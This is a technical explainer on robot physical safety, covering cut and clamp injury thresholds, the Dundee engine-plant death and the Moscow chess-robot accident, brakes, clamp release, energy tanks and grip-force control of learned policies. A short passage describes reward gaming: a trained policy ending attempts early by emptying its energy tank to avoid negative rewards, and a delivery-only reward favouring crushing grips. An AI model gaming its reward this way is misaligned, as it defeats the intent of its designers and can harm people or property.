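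A glancing blow is less dangerous. Wounds (cuts, abrasions and tendon injuries) occurred in 11 per cent of the impacts at 45 degrees and in 19 per cent at 70 degrees. The energy thresholds were 0.78 joules for the corner, 1.10 for the sheet and 2.68 for the wedge. The figure for the corner needs caution because the lightest pendulum with this shape carried 0.7 joules at its lowest speed, so the experiment could hardly have found a much lower threshold. Kirschner and colleagues call for tests at lower energies.

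Pig skin is between 1 and 6 millimetres thick, and the skin on the back of a human hand is about 2.3 millimetres thick. The team expects human thresholds to be no higher than the pig's. None of the shapes was a sharpened blade, and a kitchen knife should cut at lower energies than any of them. The drop tests are also weak evidence about a robot that keeps pushing, because the weight left resting on the paw never pressed with more than 30 newtons.

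### Keeping sharp objects out of contact applications

The contact limits in ISO 10218-2 do not cover sharp edges and points, so the cautious response is to ban sharp objects from every application in which the robot may touch a person. A robot with a sharp tool must then work behind a fence or stop whenever someone comes near. This is a minor restriction for a factory that cuts sheet metal, but it would prevent a kitchen robot from slicing vegetables while its owner works next to it.

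A ban must also cover whatever the robot picks up. In the electronics industry, robots that work next to people handle printed circuit boards, whose thin edges resemble those of the aluminium sheet. Kirschner and colleagues suggest a milder measure, which keeps the robot useful. Barriers and limits on where the robot may move prevent it from trapping a hand, so the engineer can use the higher thresholds for a hand that is free to move. These thresholds are only suitable while the space around the robot stays clear, because a hand could be trapped against an object left there, such as a toolbox.

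### Covering the tool or letting it break away

A sheath can cover the blade whenever the robot is not cutting, or the gripper can retract the tool. Either requires an extra mechanism and adds a second or two to each cut. The sheath protects people while the robot carries the knife or passes it to somebody, though it does not stop the robot from handing the knife to a child. The blade has to be exposed during the cut. A spring-loaded guard does not protect fingers then, because it slides back under pressure from a finger just as it does from a carrot.

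One robot in DLR's 2007 crash tests held its tool on a flange that broke away and triggered an emergency stop when the contact force exceeded a threshold. Haddadin and colleagues found that this 54-kilogram robot produced lower head-injury scores than their 14-kilogram arm, because only the flange and the impactor, together 1.4 kilograms, contributed to the impact. At a quarter of a metre per second, that mass has 0.04 joules of kinetic energy, just under the lowest threshold for a trapped paw. The breakaway also stops the motors from pushing on the tool, which low speed alone does not do.

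But the flange must hold during normal work. If the robot needs 60 newtons to cut through a pumpkin, the threshold has to be higher than that, and a sharp knife cuts skin at a much lower force.

### Rounding and padding

Park and colleagues found that rounding the robot's own surfaces reduces the stress considerably up to a radius of curvature of about 10 centimetres, but adds little beyond that. Padding has to be soft, and thick enough not to compress fully. Their model treats it as fully compressed once it has lost 80 per cent of its thickness, after which the hard surface underneath carries the load and the stress rises sharply. They chose 20 millimetres of padding for a 10-kilogram robot moving at 2 metres per second.

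Two centimetres of foam around a gripper make it harder to reach into a drawer or hold a small screw. Foam on the elbow and forearm interferes little with the robot's work. A knife's cutting edge has to stay sharp, so only the handle, the back of the blade and the tip can be rounded. A robot that chops vegetables rarely needs a sharp tip.

### Limits that depend on the tool

A robot can also adjust its speed limit to the tool it is holding. The software calculates the arm's effective mass in its current posture and uses injury data to find how fast the arm may move with a tool of that shape. SARA shield already works similarly and allows 0.02 joules for a narrow edge against a trapped hand, which is stricter than the pig-paw thresholds. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that a robot could move up to eight times as fast if it could tell the back of the hand from a finger, provided that people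 accept imprints on the skin.

An energy limit of 0.02 joules restricts an arm with an effective mass of 4 kilograms to 10 centimetres per second as it moves to the chopping board. Such a limit is no longer practical once the robot starts to cut. The knife has to break the material apart, overcome friction on the sides of the blade and deform the food, as Mu, Xue and Jia describe in *Dexterous Robotic Cutting Based on Fracture Mechanics and Force Control*. If a slice takes 20 newtons over 5 centimetres, the work is 1 joule, more than ten times the energy that cuts a trapped paw.

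The robot therefore needs a second, higher energy limit for cutting, which it may use only when the blade is on the food and no hand is close by. It needs cameras or other sensors to detect hands, because a force sensor cannot reliably distinguish a finger from a carrot. If the camera misses a finger under the spinach, the energy limit for cutting will not prevent an injury.

A screwdriver does less work on the way in, but it has to press while it turns, and it can slip. Suppose the robot pushes the bit into the screw with 50 newtons through a virtual spring with a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre. The spring then stores 0.63 joules. If the bit slips and nothing damps the motion, an effective mass of 4 kilograms moves forward at up to 0.56 metres per second, with more energy than the estimate for a stab. At a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre, the same push stores only 0.06 joules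 and the speed stays below 0.18 metres per second. An energy budget works well here because the engineer has to choose the stiffer spring or a gentler push to meet it. But the stiffer spring is worse for a hand already caught under the bit, because the force rises ten times as fast when the robot's target position moves further forward.

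## People held by a machine that had stopped

A machine that has caught a person can keep injuring them after it stops moving. Its pressure may prevent the person from breathing or cut off blood flow to the compressed tissue, and neither injury needs more energy from the motors.

In April 2025, an automated arm in a Michigan engine plant pinned a mechanic to a conveyor, and he died. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot in Moscow caught a boy's finger and broke it. These accidents show how a machine injures someone it is holding, and that other people may struggle to free the person. They are not evidence that energy-limiting controllers fail, because nothing suggests that either machine ran a passivity controller or kept to an energy budget.

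### The Dundee engine plant

In the early hours of April 7, 2025, Ronald Adams, a 63-year-old machine repairman, was repairing an industrial washer for engine parts at Stellantis's engine plant in Dundee, Michigan. A gantry, an overhead frame with a moving arm, carried the parts between the washer and a conveyor. MIOSHA, the state's workplace safety regulator, lists the accident in its *2025 Fatality Information*. According to the entry, a motorized arm pinned a repairman to the conveyor during maintenance and fatally crushed him. MIOSHA takes such entries from the first report of an incident and warns that they are not results of its investigation.

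The Detroit News obtained court papers that give more detail, and Novosti's *ROBOT UBIO RADNIKA* relays its report in Serbian. Two colleagues had gone on a break and left Adams working alone. ATV's *Robot ubio radnika u kompaniji*, which carries the same report, adds that one of them returned a few minutes later and found him between the arm and the conveyor. A worker described him as hunched over, with the arm pinning his right shoulder. The colleagues called an ambulance and a plant electrician to lift the arm off him. The sheriff's office told the local newspaper that the call came at about 1:25 a.m. and that Adams later died in hospital, according to The Blade's *Employee killed in workplace accident at Dundee Engine Plant* (2025).

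Novosti reports that the medical findings were catastrophic crushing injuries and "traumatic asphyxia", which means that pressure on the body stopped his breathing. White (2025), the labor editor of a socialist news site that campaigns on the case, quotes from the autopsy report, which records 18 of 24 ribs broken, a crushed breastbone and spinal fractures.

The arm must have pressed with great force to break 18 of Adams's ribs, and he might have died even if someone had lifted it off him at once. The reported findings do not separate the effect of the crush from the effect of the minutes he spent under the arm. Breaking bones also takes energy, so a strict energy limit might have made this accident less severe, if the gantry could have done its work within that limit.

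Why the arm moved is disputed. Adams's widow alleges in a lawsuit that the plant lacked adequate guards and safe procedures, and that someone had electronically bypassed a safety mechanism with a special key. The bypass would have let a person work on the washer while the equipment around it could still move. *Corporate safety mantras fail*, on the car-news site ClubAlfa, says court filings "reveal" the use of this "cheater key", but it remains an allegation. The family's lawyer says there is no evidence that Adams used the key himself. Fives Cinetic, which the lawsuit names as the washer's supplier, says the accident would not have happened if Stellantis had followed safe working procedures.

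According to the same court papers, a worker had reported two days earlier that the system moved while in a test mode. A Fives Cinetic programmer speculated to White that the gantry may have received a signal that the washer was empty and ready for another part. A judge has refused to dismiss the lawsuit, so it can continue, but has not decided who is right. In July 2026 the regulator said only that its case "remains open", according to the World Socialist Web Site's *1 year since the IWA-RFC hearing on the death of Ronald Adams* (2026).

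It is also unclear from these accounts what was holding Adams when his colleague came back. The gantry's motors may still have been pushing, its brakes may have locked, or its weight may have been resting on him. A rescuer would have to free someone differently in each case.

### The Moscow chess robot

On July 19, 2022, a seven-year-old boy was playing against a robot at a chess event in Moscow. A video published by the Telegram channel Baza shows the robot pinching his finger for several seconds before adults rush in and free him. Sergey Lazarev, president of the Moscow Chess Federation, confirmed to the news agency TASS that the robot had broken the finger.

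Lazarev said that the boy had hurried and had not given the robot time to reply. Sergey Smagin, vice-president of the Russian Chess Federation, said that the child had apparently violated the safety rules by moving too soon. The injury is well established, but the explanation comes from chess officials, not a technical investigation. Even if they are right about the timing, the designers of a chess robot should expect a seven-year-old to reach for the board too early.

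The robot didn't need a strong grip for its job. Suppose a chess piece weighs 50 grams and the coefficient of friction between the piece and each gripper finger is 0.3. The two fingers then have to press with only

$$\frac{0.05 \times 9.81}{2 \times 0.3} \approx 0.8 \text{ newtons}$$

to hold the piece. With a threefold margin, this comes to about 2.5 newtons. A gripper that can close with 100 newtons, as many industrial ones can, has 40 times the force it needs for chess. An engineer can limit the gripper's force directly, and for a task like this the limit costs almost nothing.

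### How time does harm

A person breathes in by enlarging the chest. Muscles lift the ribs, the diaphragm moves down, and air flows into the larger space. If a load presses on the chest, or on the back of someone lying face down, the muscles have to move that load with every breath.

A healthy adult can inhale with a pressure difference of roughly 1 newton per square centimetre. If a load rests on 300 square centimetres of the chest, about half a sheet of letter paper, the breathing muscles could balance about 300 newtons. This estimate is rough. The ribs carry part of the load, and a person whose belly is free can still breathe a little with the diaphragm, but someone who is struggling needs more air, and breathing muscles tire. A load that a person can breathe against for one minute may be too much after ten, so no single force separates a safe hold from a lethal one. Without oxygen, brain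 damage usually begins within about five minutes.

A strictly passive object, with no motor or controller, can kill a person by pressing on the chest. MIOSHA lists the April 2025 death of a 45-year-old school employee who was found under a metal filing cabinet. The autopsy gave compression of the chest as the cause.

The same list includes a case in which an overturned mower pinned a 33-year-old laborer for about five minutes before coworkers removed it. The laborer died three days later. The entry gives no medical cause of death, so it cannot be used to set five minutes as the threshold for a fatal injury.

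One kind of energy tank has an advantage when a robot presses on a person's chest, because breathing drains it. Suppose the robot's motors press with 140 newtons and the chest still moves by 5 millimetres. The person does 0.7 joules of work on the robot when breathing in, and the robot does the same amount of work on the person when the chest sinks again. The tank described in 2023 by Zanella, Palli and colleagues ignores incoming energy, so the software subtracts 0.7 joules for every breath. At 15 breaths a minute, that is about 10 joules a minute, and a small tank would soon run out and switch off the push.

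An energy tank that adds back the energy returned by the person would stay at the same level. Even a stricter tank, which does not add it back, drains more slowly as the person's breaths become shallower. It stops draining when the load is too heavy for the chest to move, so it gives no protection in the most dangerous case.

In an arm or a leg, the harm comes from a lack of blood flow. Blood pressure is around 0.4 newtons per square centimetre in the smallest vessels and peaks at about 1.6 in the arteries. The industrial rule allows a lasting clamp to press on the back of the hand with 190 newtons per square centimetre, more than a hundred times the peak arterial pressure. A clamp well within the rule can therefore stop the blood flow beneath it.

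Stopping the blood flow to a limb for a short time does no harm. A blood-pressure cuff does this briefly to a whole arm, and surgeons keep a similar cuff inflated for an hour or more. After several hours, muscle begins to die. When the pressure comes off, substances from the dead muscle enter the bloodstream and can damage the kidneys or stop the heart. Rescuers who reach somebody after hours under a machine should therefore have medical help at hand before they lift it.

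The time available to free someone depends on which body part is trapped. The force of the clamp broke the finger in Moscow, and a quicker release could only have shortened the pain. A person with a compressed chest has minutes, while a trapped limb may recover fully after an hour. The rule's clamping limits do not reflect these differences.

### Brakes hold the position

After a protective stop, many robot arms lock their joints with brakes. A spring closes each brake and an electric current holds it open, so the arm also locks when the power fails. This prevents the arm from dropping its load or collapsing onto someone. Locking is the right response unless the arm is holding someone.

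If a robot arm is pressing someone's hand against a table when it stops, its brakes keep the hand clamped. A force of 140 newtons, the rule's limit, compresses the flesh of a hand by about 1.9 millimetres. If the brakes lock then, the gap between the arm and the table stays 1.9 millimetres narrower than the uncompressed hand. The force falls somewhat as the tissue slowly yields, but the hand remains stuck. If the arm sinks another millimetre as the brakes engage, the force rises by 75 newtons.

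Brakes also remove the protection that a soft controller provides. A controller that lowers the robot's stiffness in contact, as described for the hand on the table, works only while the motors can move the joints, and a locked joint is far stiffer than any virtual spring.

Pushing the arm away by hand is difficult, especially when it is nearly straight, because that posture multiplies the brake's resistance just as it multiplies the motor's push. Suppose the elbow of the two-link arm from the earlier example has a brake that slips at 40 newton metres, the same torque as its motor. A person pushing the tip back towards the shoulder would have to overcome at least 200 newtons at a bend of 60 degrees and 1,147 newtons at 10 degrees.

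Someone therefore has to press the emergency stop before the arm reaches the person. When somebody is inside a machine, the plant at Dundee now posts a second worker outside to press the stop, according to the programmer whom White interviewed. This can save the person inside if the second worker reacts in time. After contact, the button may only hold the arm in place. Lockout is better protection for maintenance work, because workers switch off the machine's power and lock the switch before they enter.

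### A gripper has its own motor

An energy tank for a robot arm usually subtracts only the work done by the arm's joints. The gripper has its own motor or air supply, so its work isn't counted. It can close on a finger without the arm's joints moving.

Counting the gripper's energy toward the limit would not help much, because a squeeze of 100 newtons takes less than 0.07 joules at the stiffness the rule assumes for a hand. Some grippers also hold without power, using a spring or a screw that cannot turn backwards. This stops the robot from dropping a heavy part on somebody's foot when the electricity fails, but it also keeps hold of a trapped finger.

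A force sensor in the robot's wrist may also miss the squeeze. The finger pushes on each jaw of the gripper with 100 newtons, in opposite directions. These forces cancel before they reach the wrist, so the sensor measures only the slight pull of the hand. To detect the squeeze, the robot has to measure the force in the jaws or the current in the gripper's motor.

Opening the gripper frees the finger, but it also drops whatever else is in the jaws. This doesn't matter for a chess piece, but a robot carrying a pan of hot oil needs to detect whether it has caught a hand before it opens the gripper.

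### Weight presses without power

An 80-kilogram humanoid robot weighs about 785 newtons. If it falls and comes to rest with its full weight across a person's chest, the force is more than five times the 140 newtons that the rule allows for a clamp there. Spread over 300 square centimetres, the pressure is 2.6 newtons per square centimetre, which is far below any limit meant to protect skin but more than twice the pressure that the breathing muscles can balance, according to the estimate above.

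As the robot sinks 2 centimetres into the person's body, gravity does about 16 joules of work and the motors do none, so the robot's energy account does not change. After that nothing moves. A low energy budget can make the situation worse, because the robot needs energy to get up. Raising its centre of mass by half a metre takes about 390 joules, not counting losses.

When an energy tank runs out, it cuts the motors' torque to zero, and the effect depends on the machine. An arm that moves horizontally releases the person. An arm above a person comes down under its own weight unless brakes or gravity compensation hold it, and a humanoid already lying on someone stays there.

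### Detecting a clamp

To release a person automatically, a robot first has to recognise that it has caught someone. *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration* (Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for this and tests it on a parallel robot, in which three legs move a small platform in a plane. Each leg has a motor at its base and a knee that turns freely, and a hand in the knee gets caught when the leg folds.

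The robot has no sensors on its surface. Much like DLR's arm, it detects contact by estimating the outside force from its motion and motor torques, a thousand times a second. It reacts when the estimate reaches 10 newtons.

The estimated force differs between a collision and a clamp. A collision applies one force to the robot, while a clamped object pushes the two links of a leg apart, applying two forces that partly cancel. One neural network uses the estimated force to distinguish the two cases. If it detects a clamp, a second network identifies the leg, also using the fact that the combined force from a clamped leg points through the joint between that leg and the platform.

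The team collected about 80,000 measurements in three postures of the robot and tested the networks in postures they had not been trained on. The first network recognised 80 per cent of the clamping cases and 85 per cent of the collisions. The second identified the correct leg in more than 90 per cent of cases.

So the software misclassifies one clamp in five as a collision. If the two networks' errors are independent, the robot opens the correct leg in only about 72 per cent of clamps.

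The 15 per cent of collisions that the network mistakes for clamps may matter more in daily use. If nine out of ten contacts were collisions, the network would correctly identify 80 clamps in 1,000 contacts and mistake 135 collisions for clamps. In most cases where the network reported a clamp, the robot would therefore turn its platform next to a person who was free to move away. The percentages also refer to single measurements, many of which come from the same contact and resemble each other, so they don't show how often the network would misclassify a whole accident on another machine.

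### Backing away, going weightless and opening the joint

Mohammad and colleagues compared several reactions. One backs the robot away by setting a new target 50 millimetres further along the direction of the estimated force, without having to locate the contact on the robot. Another is a weightless mode, in which the motors carry only the robot's own weight, so that a light push should move it. A third opens the joint by turning the platform 5 degrees in the direction that the software calculates will widen the angle of the clamped knee.

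The table shows what happened when the robot caught an object at 5 centimetres per second.

| Reaction | Result in the clamping test | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Backing away | Ended the contact fastest | Something may be behind the robot |
| Weightless mode | Did not end the contact | Resistance in the motors holds the robot in place |
| Opening the joint | Ended the contact | Depends on choosing the right leg |
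| Backing away and opening together | Ended the contact, but more slowly than backing away alone | Combines both weaknesses |

In the cases where contact ended, it ended in less than 110 milliseconds. The weightless mode failed because the motors' magnets pull the rotor towards certain positions, and the team had not compensated for this effect. An ordinary industrial arm has gears between its motors and joints, and their friction would probably hold a trapped hand even more firmly.

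In a collision, the weightless mode ended the contact sooner than backing away did. At 25 centimetres per second, it took 34 milliseconds from the start of the reaction, compared with 74 for backing away. Backing away took longer because of wind-up in the virtual spring. To keep the motion smooth, the software plans the retreat from the target inside the obstacle, so the spring keeps pushing briefly while the target moves back out.

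Lowering the robot's stiffness during the retreat ends the contact sooner. In a collision at about 40 centimetres per second, the contact ended after 55 milliseconds with the softest setting and after 100 milliseconds with the stiffest. Planning the retreat from the robot's actual position would also be faster, but would cause a jerk.

Forces peaked at 70 newtons in collisions with the platform and 60 newtons in clamps, well within the rule's limit for a clamped hand. Whenever the release succeeded, contact ended within 130 milliseconds. This is good evidence that a robot can release a clamp quickly using its built-in sensors, but the conditions were favourable because the moving parts are light and the motors drive the joints without gears. A heavy gantry has far more momentum to lose before it can reverse.

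An error by the networks does little harm on this robot, because backing away worked best and needs no decision about the leg. An error could still make the robot turn the platform the wrong way and close the knee further, so the software has a second threshold. If the force reaches 40 newtons, the software switches to the weightless mode, on the assumption that the current reaction is making things worse, and the motors stop pushing. But the weightless mode was the only reaction that left the object trapped in the clamping test, so somebody may still have to open the leg by hand.

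Other machines may have to open the joint to free the person. If an ordinary robot arm catches someone's hand between its upper arm and forearm, pulling the tip back along the direction of a force can fold the elbow further. In that case, the software has to identify which joint has closed.

A humanoid can't rely on a weightless mode, because it has no fixed base to carry its weight, as an arm bolted to the floor does. A humanoid lying on a person can take its weight off them only by pushing against the floor with its limbs or by rolling off. If a hand or knee slips while it is pushing, its weight comes down on the person again.

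### Retreating into a second clamp

A robot that backs away from one person may trap another, or trap the same person's other hand. A robot would need to retreat only a few millimetres to free a hand that it has compressed by 1.9 millimetres. A retreat of 50 millimetres, as in the 2023 experiments, leaves more room to pull the hand out, but it can also close a gap that had been wide enough for a hand.

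*SafePR*, the 2025 study from the same group, covers related dangers that arise from the robot's own structure when it retreats to free a person. Two of its legs may collide, or it may enter a posture in which its motors lose control of the platform, and the controller may then command very high torques. Either could injure the person.

The software therefore gives these limits priority over the retreat. It can do this because the retreat fixes the robot's motion in only one direction, away from the contact. The robot can still move in other ways, such as turning the platform, to keep its legs apart.

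In 72 collisions and clamps at speeds of up to 1.5 metres per second, the robot ended each contact within 25 to 275 milliseconds, before the half-second point at which the industrial rule halves its limits. The speeds were also well above the roughly 0.4 metres per second of the 2023 tests. However, the added limits concern the robot's own legs and postures, and do not stop the platform from backing into a table with another hand on it.

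Retracing the path may be safer than retreating in a new direction. Mohammad and colleagues describe an earlier method for ordinary robot arms that runs the planned movement backwards after an unintended contact. The robot then moves through space that was empty a moment ago, but a person may have entered it since. A hand moving at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 centimetres in a tenth of a second. A safety system like SARA shield could check the retreat for possible clamps before the robot makes it, but it would need cameras or other sensors that cover the space behind the robot.

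### Release by hand

When the software has failed or the power is off, people have to free the trapped person themselves. Many robot arms have a switch or lever that opens the brakes so that someone can push the joints by hand. This is fairly safe with a horizontal axis, but with a vertical axis the rescuer has to support the arm first. Opening a brake that is holding up 30 kilograms can add almost 300 newtons to the load on the person underneath.

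The rescuer also has to know which brake to release and be strong enough to move the part it was holding. At Dundee, the colleagues sent for an electrician. In Moscow, several adults were standing close enough to free the boy within seconds. An elderly person who lives alone with an 80-kilogram humanoid may have nobody to lift it.

Automatic release is most valuable for someone who is alone, as Adams was, but it conflicts with the usual emergency procedure. A robot needs power to back away, so if a colleague presses an emergency stop that cuts the power, the brakes lock and the robot stops before it has freed the person. The manufacturer can keep the motors powered for a short, slow retreat after the button is pressed, or fit a separate release button. With either design, workers need to practise using the right control, because someone with a compressed chest may not have time for them to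 look it up.

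## Fragile objects handled by trained robots

A robot that handles household goods can break them with far less energy than it needs for its work. Lifting a one-kilogram pan half a metre takes 4.9 joules, while cracking an egg by squeezing it takes about a thousandth of that. A single energy budget that lets the robot lift the pan therefore also lets it crack the egg.

The task energy is the least energy that a tank must hold for the robot to finish a task. For the pan, it is at least 4.9 joules. Zanella and colleagues (2023) point out that the task energy depends on the tank as well as the task. For example, a tank that recovers energy when the arm brakes can start with less energy than one that doesn't.

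### The energy that breaks an egg

Galic, Filipovic and colleagues (2019), in *Physical and mechanical characteristics of Hisex Brown hen eggs*, squeezed 360 eggs slowly between steel plates until the shells broke. The eggs broke at an average of 31 to 37 newtons when squeezed across the middle, depending on how the hens were housed, and withstood 45 to 54 newtons when squeezed lengthwise with the load on the pointed end. The shells deformed by only about a fifth of a millimetre, so breaking them took little energy, between 2.5 and 5.1 thousandths of a joule on average. The team calculated this energy as half the force times the deformation, which assumes that the force rises linearly with deformation. *The avian egg exhibits general allometric invariances in mechanical design* supports this assumption, as the load in its compression tests rose almost linearly until the shell fractured.

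Lifting a 62-gram egg by half a metre takes 0.3 joules, which is 60 to 120 times the energy that breaks it. Even an energy budget just large enough for this lift would therefore be enough to crush the egg. Limits made for people are also too high. The industrial rule implies a limit of 0.13 joules for a clamped hand, which is enough to break 25 to 50 eggs, and its 140-newton limit is at least two and a half times the force a shell can bear.

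Fruit tolerates more energy, but the damage may not be visible at first. *Determination of spectral resolutions for multispectral detection of apple bruises* used a pendulum to bruise apples, with an impact energy of 0.33 joules for a light bruise and 1.11 joules for a heavy one. *Classification Learning of Latent Bruise Damage to Apples* describes bruises under the skin that are invisible to the naked eye. A 64-gram steel ball caused them when dropped from 2 to 32 centimetres, which corresponds to 0.013 to 0.2 joules. The 4-kilogram arm from the earlier examples, moving at a quarter of a metre per second, has enough energy to cause such a bruise, at least if it hits the apple with something as small and hard as the ball.

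An engineer could budget the gripper's squeezing energy separately, since the arm does the lifting. But the gripper also has to overcome friction in its own mechanism. If that friction is 1 newton and the fingers travel 2 centimetres, closing the gripper takes 0.02 joules before it touches the egg, at least four times the energy that breaks the shell. Two soft finger pads with a stiffness of 20,000 newtons per metre also absorb about 0.05 joules by the time the force reaches 31 newtons. With these pads, the gripper does some twenty times as much work to break the same egg with the same force.

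An energy budget for the gripper's virtual spring works better but, as with the hand on the table, it limits the force only if the engineer also fixes the spring's stiffness. It is simpler to limit the force directly.

### Training a policy with an energy tank

In the door-opening test described earlier, Zanella and colleagues put an energy tank around a policy that had already learned its task. They also trained a policy with the tank in place from the beginning, in a simulation where a motor had to swing a hanging rod up and balance it upright. The tank initially held the most energy that a policy trained without a tank had used in any of 100 attempts. Whenever the tank ran out, the attempt ended and the next one began with a full tank.

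This arrangement works only if the policy never receives a negative reward. Otherwise, the policy can improve its score by emptying the tank early, which ends the attempt and stops the negative rewards.

Zanella and colleagues repeated the training five times. The policies with and without the tank reached about the same score and balanced the rod equally well, but the one with the tank took longer to learn. The policy without a tank used up to almost 50 times as much energy during training. The policy with the tank also needed less energy once it had learned the task, so limiting energy during training can make a policy more efficient.

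The energy tank limited only the work done by the motors. The rod touched nothing, so this experiment cannot show whether a policy that uses little energy is also gentle. In the door test, the arm gripped a handle, but its tank did not limit the contact force.

### Finding the way through a maze by touch

Zhang, Solak and colleagues (2025) did measure force in a later experiment, reported in *Passivity-Centric Safe Reinforcement Learning for Contact-Rich Robotic Tasks*. They trained a Franka arm to get through a maze without a camera, so it had to feel its way along the walls. At each step, the policy set a movement of up to 3 centimetres in each of two directions and a stiffness of 300 to 1,000 newtons per metre for the virtual spring.

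Training used a force limit of 40 newtons for every policy. Hard collisions lowered the reward, and an attempt ended as soon as the force exceeded the limit. A separate network estimated the risk of each action, and a recovery policy took over when the risk was high. Some policies also trained with an energy budget, and some of those had a limit on how fast the robot could use that energy. The table shows how each trained policy did in 300 simulated attempts.

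| Limits during training and testing | Success | Force violations | Empty tank | Energy flow violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 N | 100% | 0 | Not checked | Not checked |
| 40 N and 8 J | 99.3% | 2 | 0 | Not checked |
| 40 N and 4 J | 91.3% | 0 | 26 | Not checked |
| 40 N, 8 J and 0.7 W | 62% | 0 | 7 | 0 |

The policy trained with the force limit alone never exceeded 40 newtons in these tests, so it did not need the energy limits to keep its force that low. The limited range of permitted actions probably helped too. If the software measures each movement from the arm's actual position, the spring can pull with at most about 42 newtons, even at its stiffest and with the longest diagonal movement.

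Energy limits seemed to reduce force during training. Force violations generally became rarer as the energy budget shrank, and they disappeared when Zhang and colleagues added the limit on energy flow. However, an attempt ended at the first violation of any limit, so the flow limit may have stopped many attempts before the force could build up. Like other power limits, the flow limit has no effect while the arm is stationary.

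Zhang and colleagues then added a software layer that keeps any policy passive, with an energy budget of 6 joules and a flow limit of 0.5 watts. When the budget runs out, the layer stops the stiffness from rising but does not switch the spring off. The layer prevented all energy violations, and most policies completed more attempts with it. The policy trained with an 8-joule budget still exceeded the force limit twice. The policy trained only with the force limit used up its budget fastest, while the one trained with a 4-joule budget used the least energy. The 8-joule policy was about as quick as the one without energy limits and used less energy.

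On the real arm, each policy had three trials. The three policies trained with energy limits completed all nine of their trials, while the policy trained without the limits failed once because it pushed too hard where the maze turns. One failure in three trials could be chance. According to the paper's text, the added layer kept this policy passive, but according to the caption for the failed trial, its behavior was non-passive. If the text is right, the trial is an example of a passive robot pressing too hard.

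The force limit is therefore the best-supported explanation for the low forces in simulation. The experiment cannot show how much force passivity alone would have prevented, because every policy trained with the force limit. Even 40 newtons would be too much for an egg squeezed across the middle.

### How a policy learns to squeeze

When a robot learns by trial and error, the reward often depends only on whether the object arrives. Let $D(F)$ be the chance of dropping the object at a grip force $F$, and $B(F)$ the chance of breaking it. If a broken object costs $c$ times as much as a dropped one, a sensible reward would on average come to

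$$R(F) = 1 - D(F) - c\,B(F)$$

A reward for delivery alone leaves out the last term. A firmer grip rarely drops things, so the policy that earns the most reward uses the strongest grip available. Suppose raising the force on an egg from 5 to 50 newtons reduces drops from 3 in 100 to 1 in 100 but breaks nearly every shell. A simulator that treats the egg as a rigid body would not register the breakage, so the change would count as an improvement of two percentage points.

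Most vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements, learn by copying demonstrations instead. They can acquire the same habit from how engineers prepare the data. Park, In and colleagues (2026) explain in *ManiPhysicsBench* that the training data often reduce the gripper's position to two values, open and closed. The model then learns when to close the gripper but not how far.

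The gripper behaves much like a virtual spring, with a target opening instead of a target position. If its stiffness is 1,000 newtons per metre and its target is fully closed, it squeezes an egg 44 millimetres wide with 44 newtons. A target opening of 40 millimetres would reduce this to 4 newtons. At the same target opening, the gripper squeezes a wider object harder, regardless of how fragile it is, until the motor reaches its maximum force.

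Park and colleagues tested publicly available policies in simulation. They recorded where and how hard the gripper pressed, then used published material data to calculate whether that grip would have damaged the object. The table shows the averages for ten policies on a small WidowX arm.

| Object | Task completed | Task completed without damage |
|---|---|---|
| Egg | 45.0% | 0.8% |
| Boiled potato | 60.0% | 0.8% |
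| Paper cup | 33.3% | 3.3% |
| Strawberry | 55.0% | 9.2% |
| Cherry tomato | 73.3% | 65.0% |
| Walnut | 56.7% | 56.7% |

The percentages for the egg correspond to 54 deliveries, one of which left the shell intact. Across all objects that are at all easy to damage, the policies completed 48.3 per cent of tasks, but only 13.5 per cent without damage. In a second simulation with a Panda arm, these figures fell to 12.3 and 1.9 per cent. The gripper commands clustered around fully open and fully closed, and the pattern was much the same for eggs and walnuts.

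These numbers are good evidence that the policies do not adapt their grip to the object, because the commands alone show this, but weaker evidence of how many eggs a real robot would break. The force depends on the stiffness set for the gripper, and nobody has yet checked the damage predictions with a physical robot. The model's breaking loads were off by 8 to 21 per cent when compared with published tests on half eggshells. Including damage from drops, which the assessment leaves out, would make the results worse.

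To reduce the damage, Park and colleagues retrained one of the policies with gripper targets that depended on the object. They used a language model to pick out the demonstrations with fragile objects, then calculated how far the gripper should close on each object. The share of completed tasks that left the object undamaged rose from 19.6 to 64.3 per cent, but the policy completed far fewer tasks, 38.9 per cent instead of 70.8. The share of all tasks completed without damage still rose from 13.9 to 25 per cent.

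The results varied widely between objects. The retrained policy delivered seven of twelve boiled potatoes, all undamaged, while the original delivered eleven and damaged them all. The retrained policy delivered only one egg, which it broke. It also did badly with paper and plastic cups, apparently because the demonstrations labeled both simply as cups. It still closed the gripper almost fully on a slippery ice cube, so its grip had not weakened on every object. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the new targets, because the retrained policy also used less training data and a different training method.

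### Choosing a force limit

A force cap in the gripper would prevent the hardest squeezes whatever the policy has learned. With the same friction as in the chess example, each finger has to press on an egg with only about 1 newton to hold it, and the shell breaks at 31 newtons or more. A cap of 15 newtons would protect most eggs and still hold them with a wide margin. But a gripper with that cap would drop a two-kilogram pot, which needs 33 newtons from each finger.

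The cap therefore has to depend on the object, but a camera cannot measure its strength. Galic and colleagues found that eggs from caged hens withstood about 17 per cent more force than eggs from aviaries. *Quality and Processing Behavior of Egg White and Yolk* found no such difference between barn and free-range eggs, which both broke at about 48 newtons. Individual eggs varied by several newtons in both studies. A generous margin covers these differences in eggs, but a cracked glass or an overripe strawberry may be much weaker than it looks.

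In *Exp-Force*, Shang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well a robot can choose its grip force from a photograph. They asked a vision-language model, a neural network that answers questions about images, for the smallest force that would lift an object. In one version, the model received only the photograph and information about the task and gripper. In the other, it also received the measured forces for seven similar objects. They had measured these forces by starting with a very light grip and tightening it each time the object slipped.

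They then made 150 grasps of 30 new objects with each version. Without examples, the model chose a suitable force in 63 per cent of cases, too much in 34 per cent and too little in 3 per cent. With examples, it chose a suitable force in 87.3 per cent, too much in 1.3 per cent and too little in 11.3 per cent. The examples prevented many hard squeezes but led to more failed lifts and drops.

In this count, a force was excessive if it was more than three times the minimum or more than 4 newtons above it, so an excessive force didn't always cause damage. For an opened box of crackers, the model without examples estimated a low coefficient of friction and chose 5.5 newtons, which crushed the box. With examples, it chose 2 newtons and the box wasn't crushed. A paper cup crumpled slightly at a total of 0.5 newtons from both fingers.

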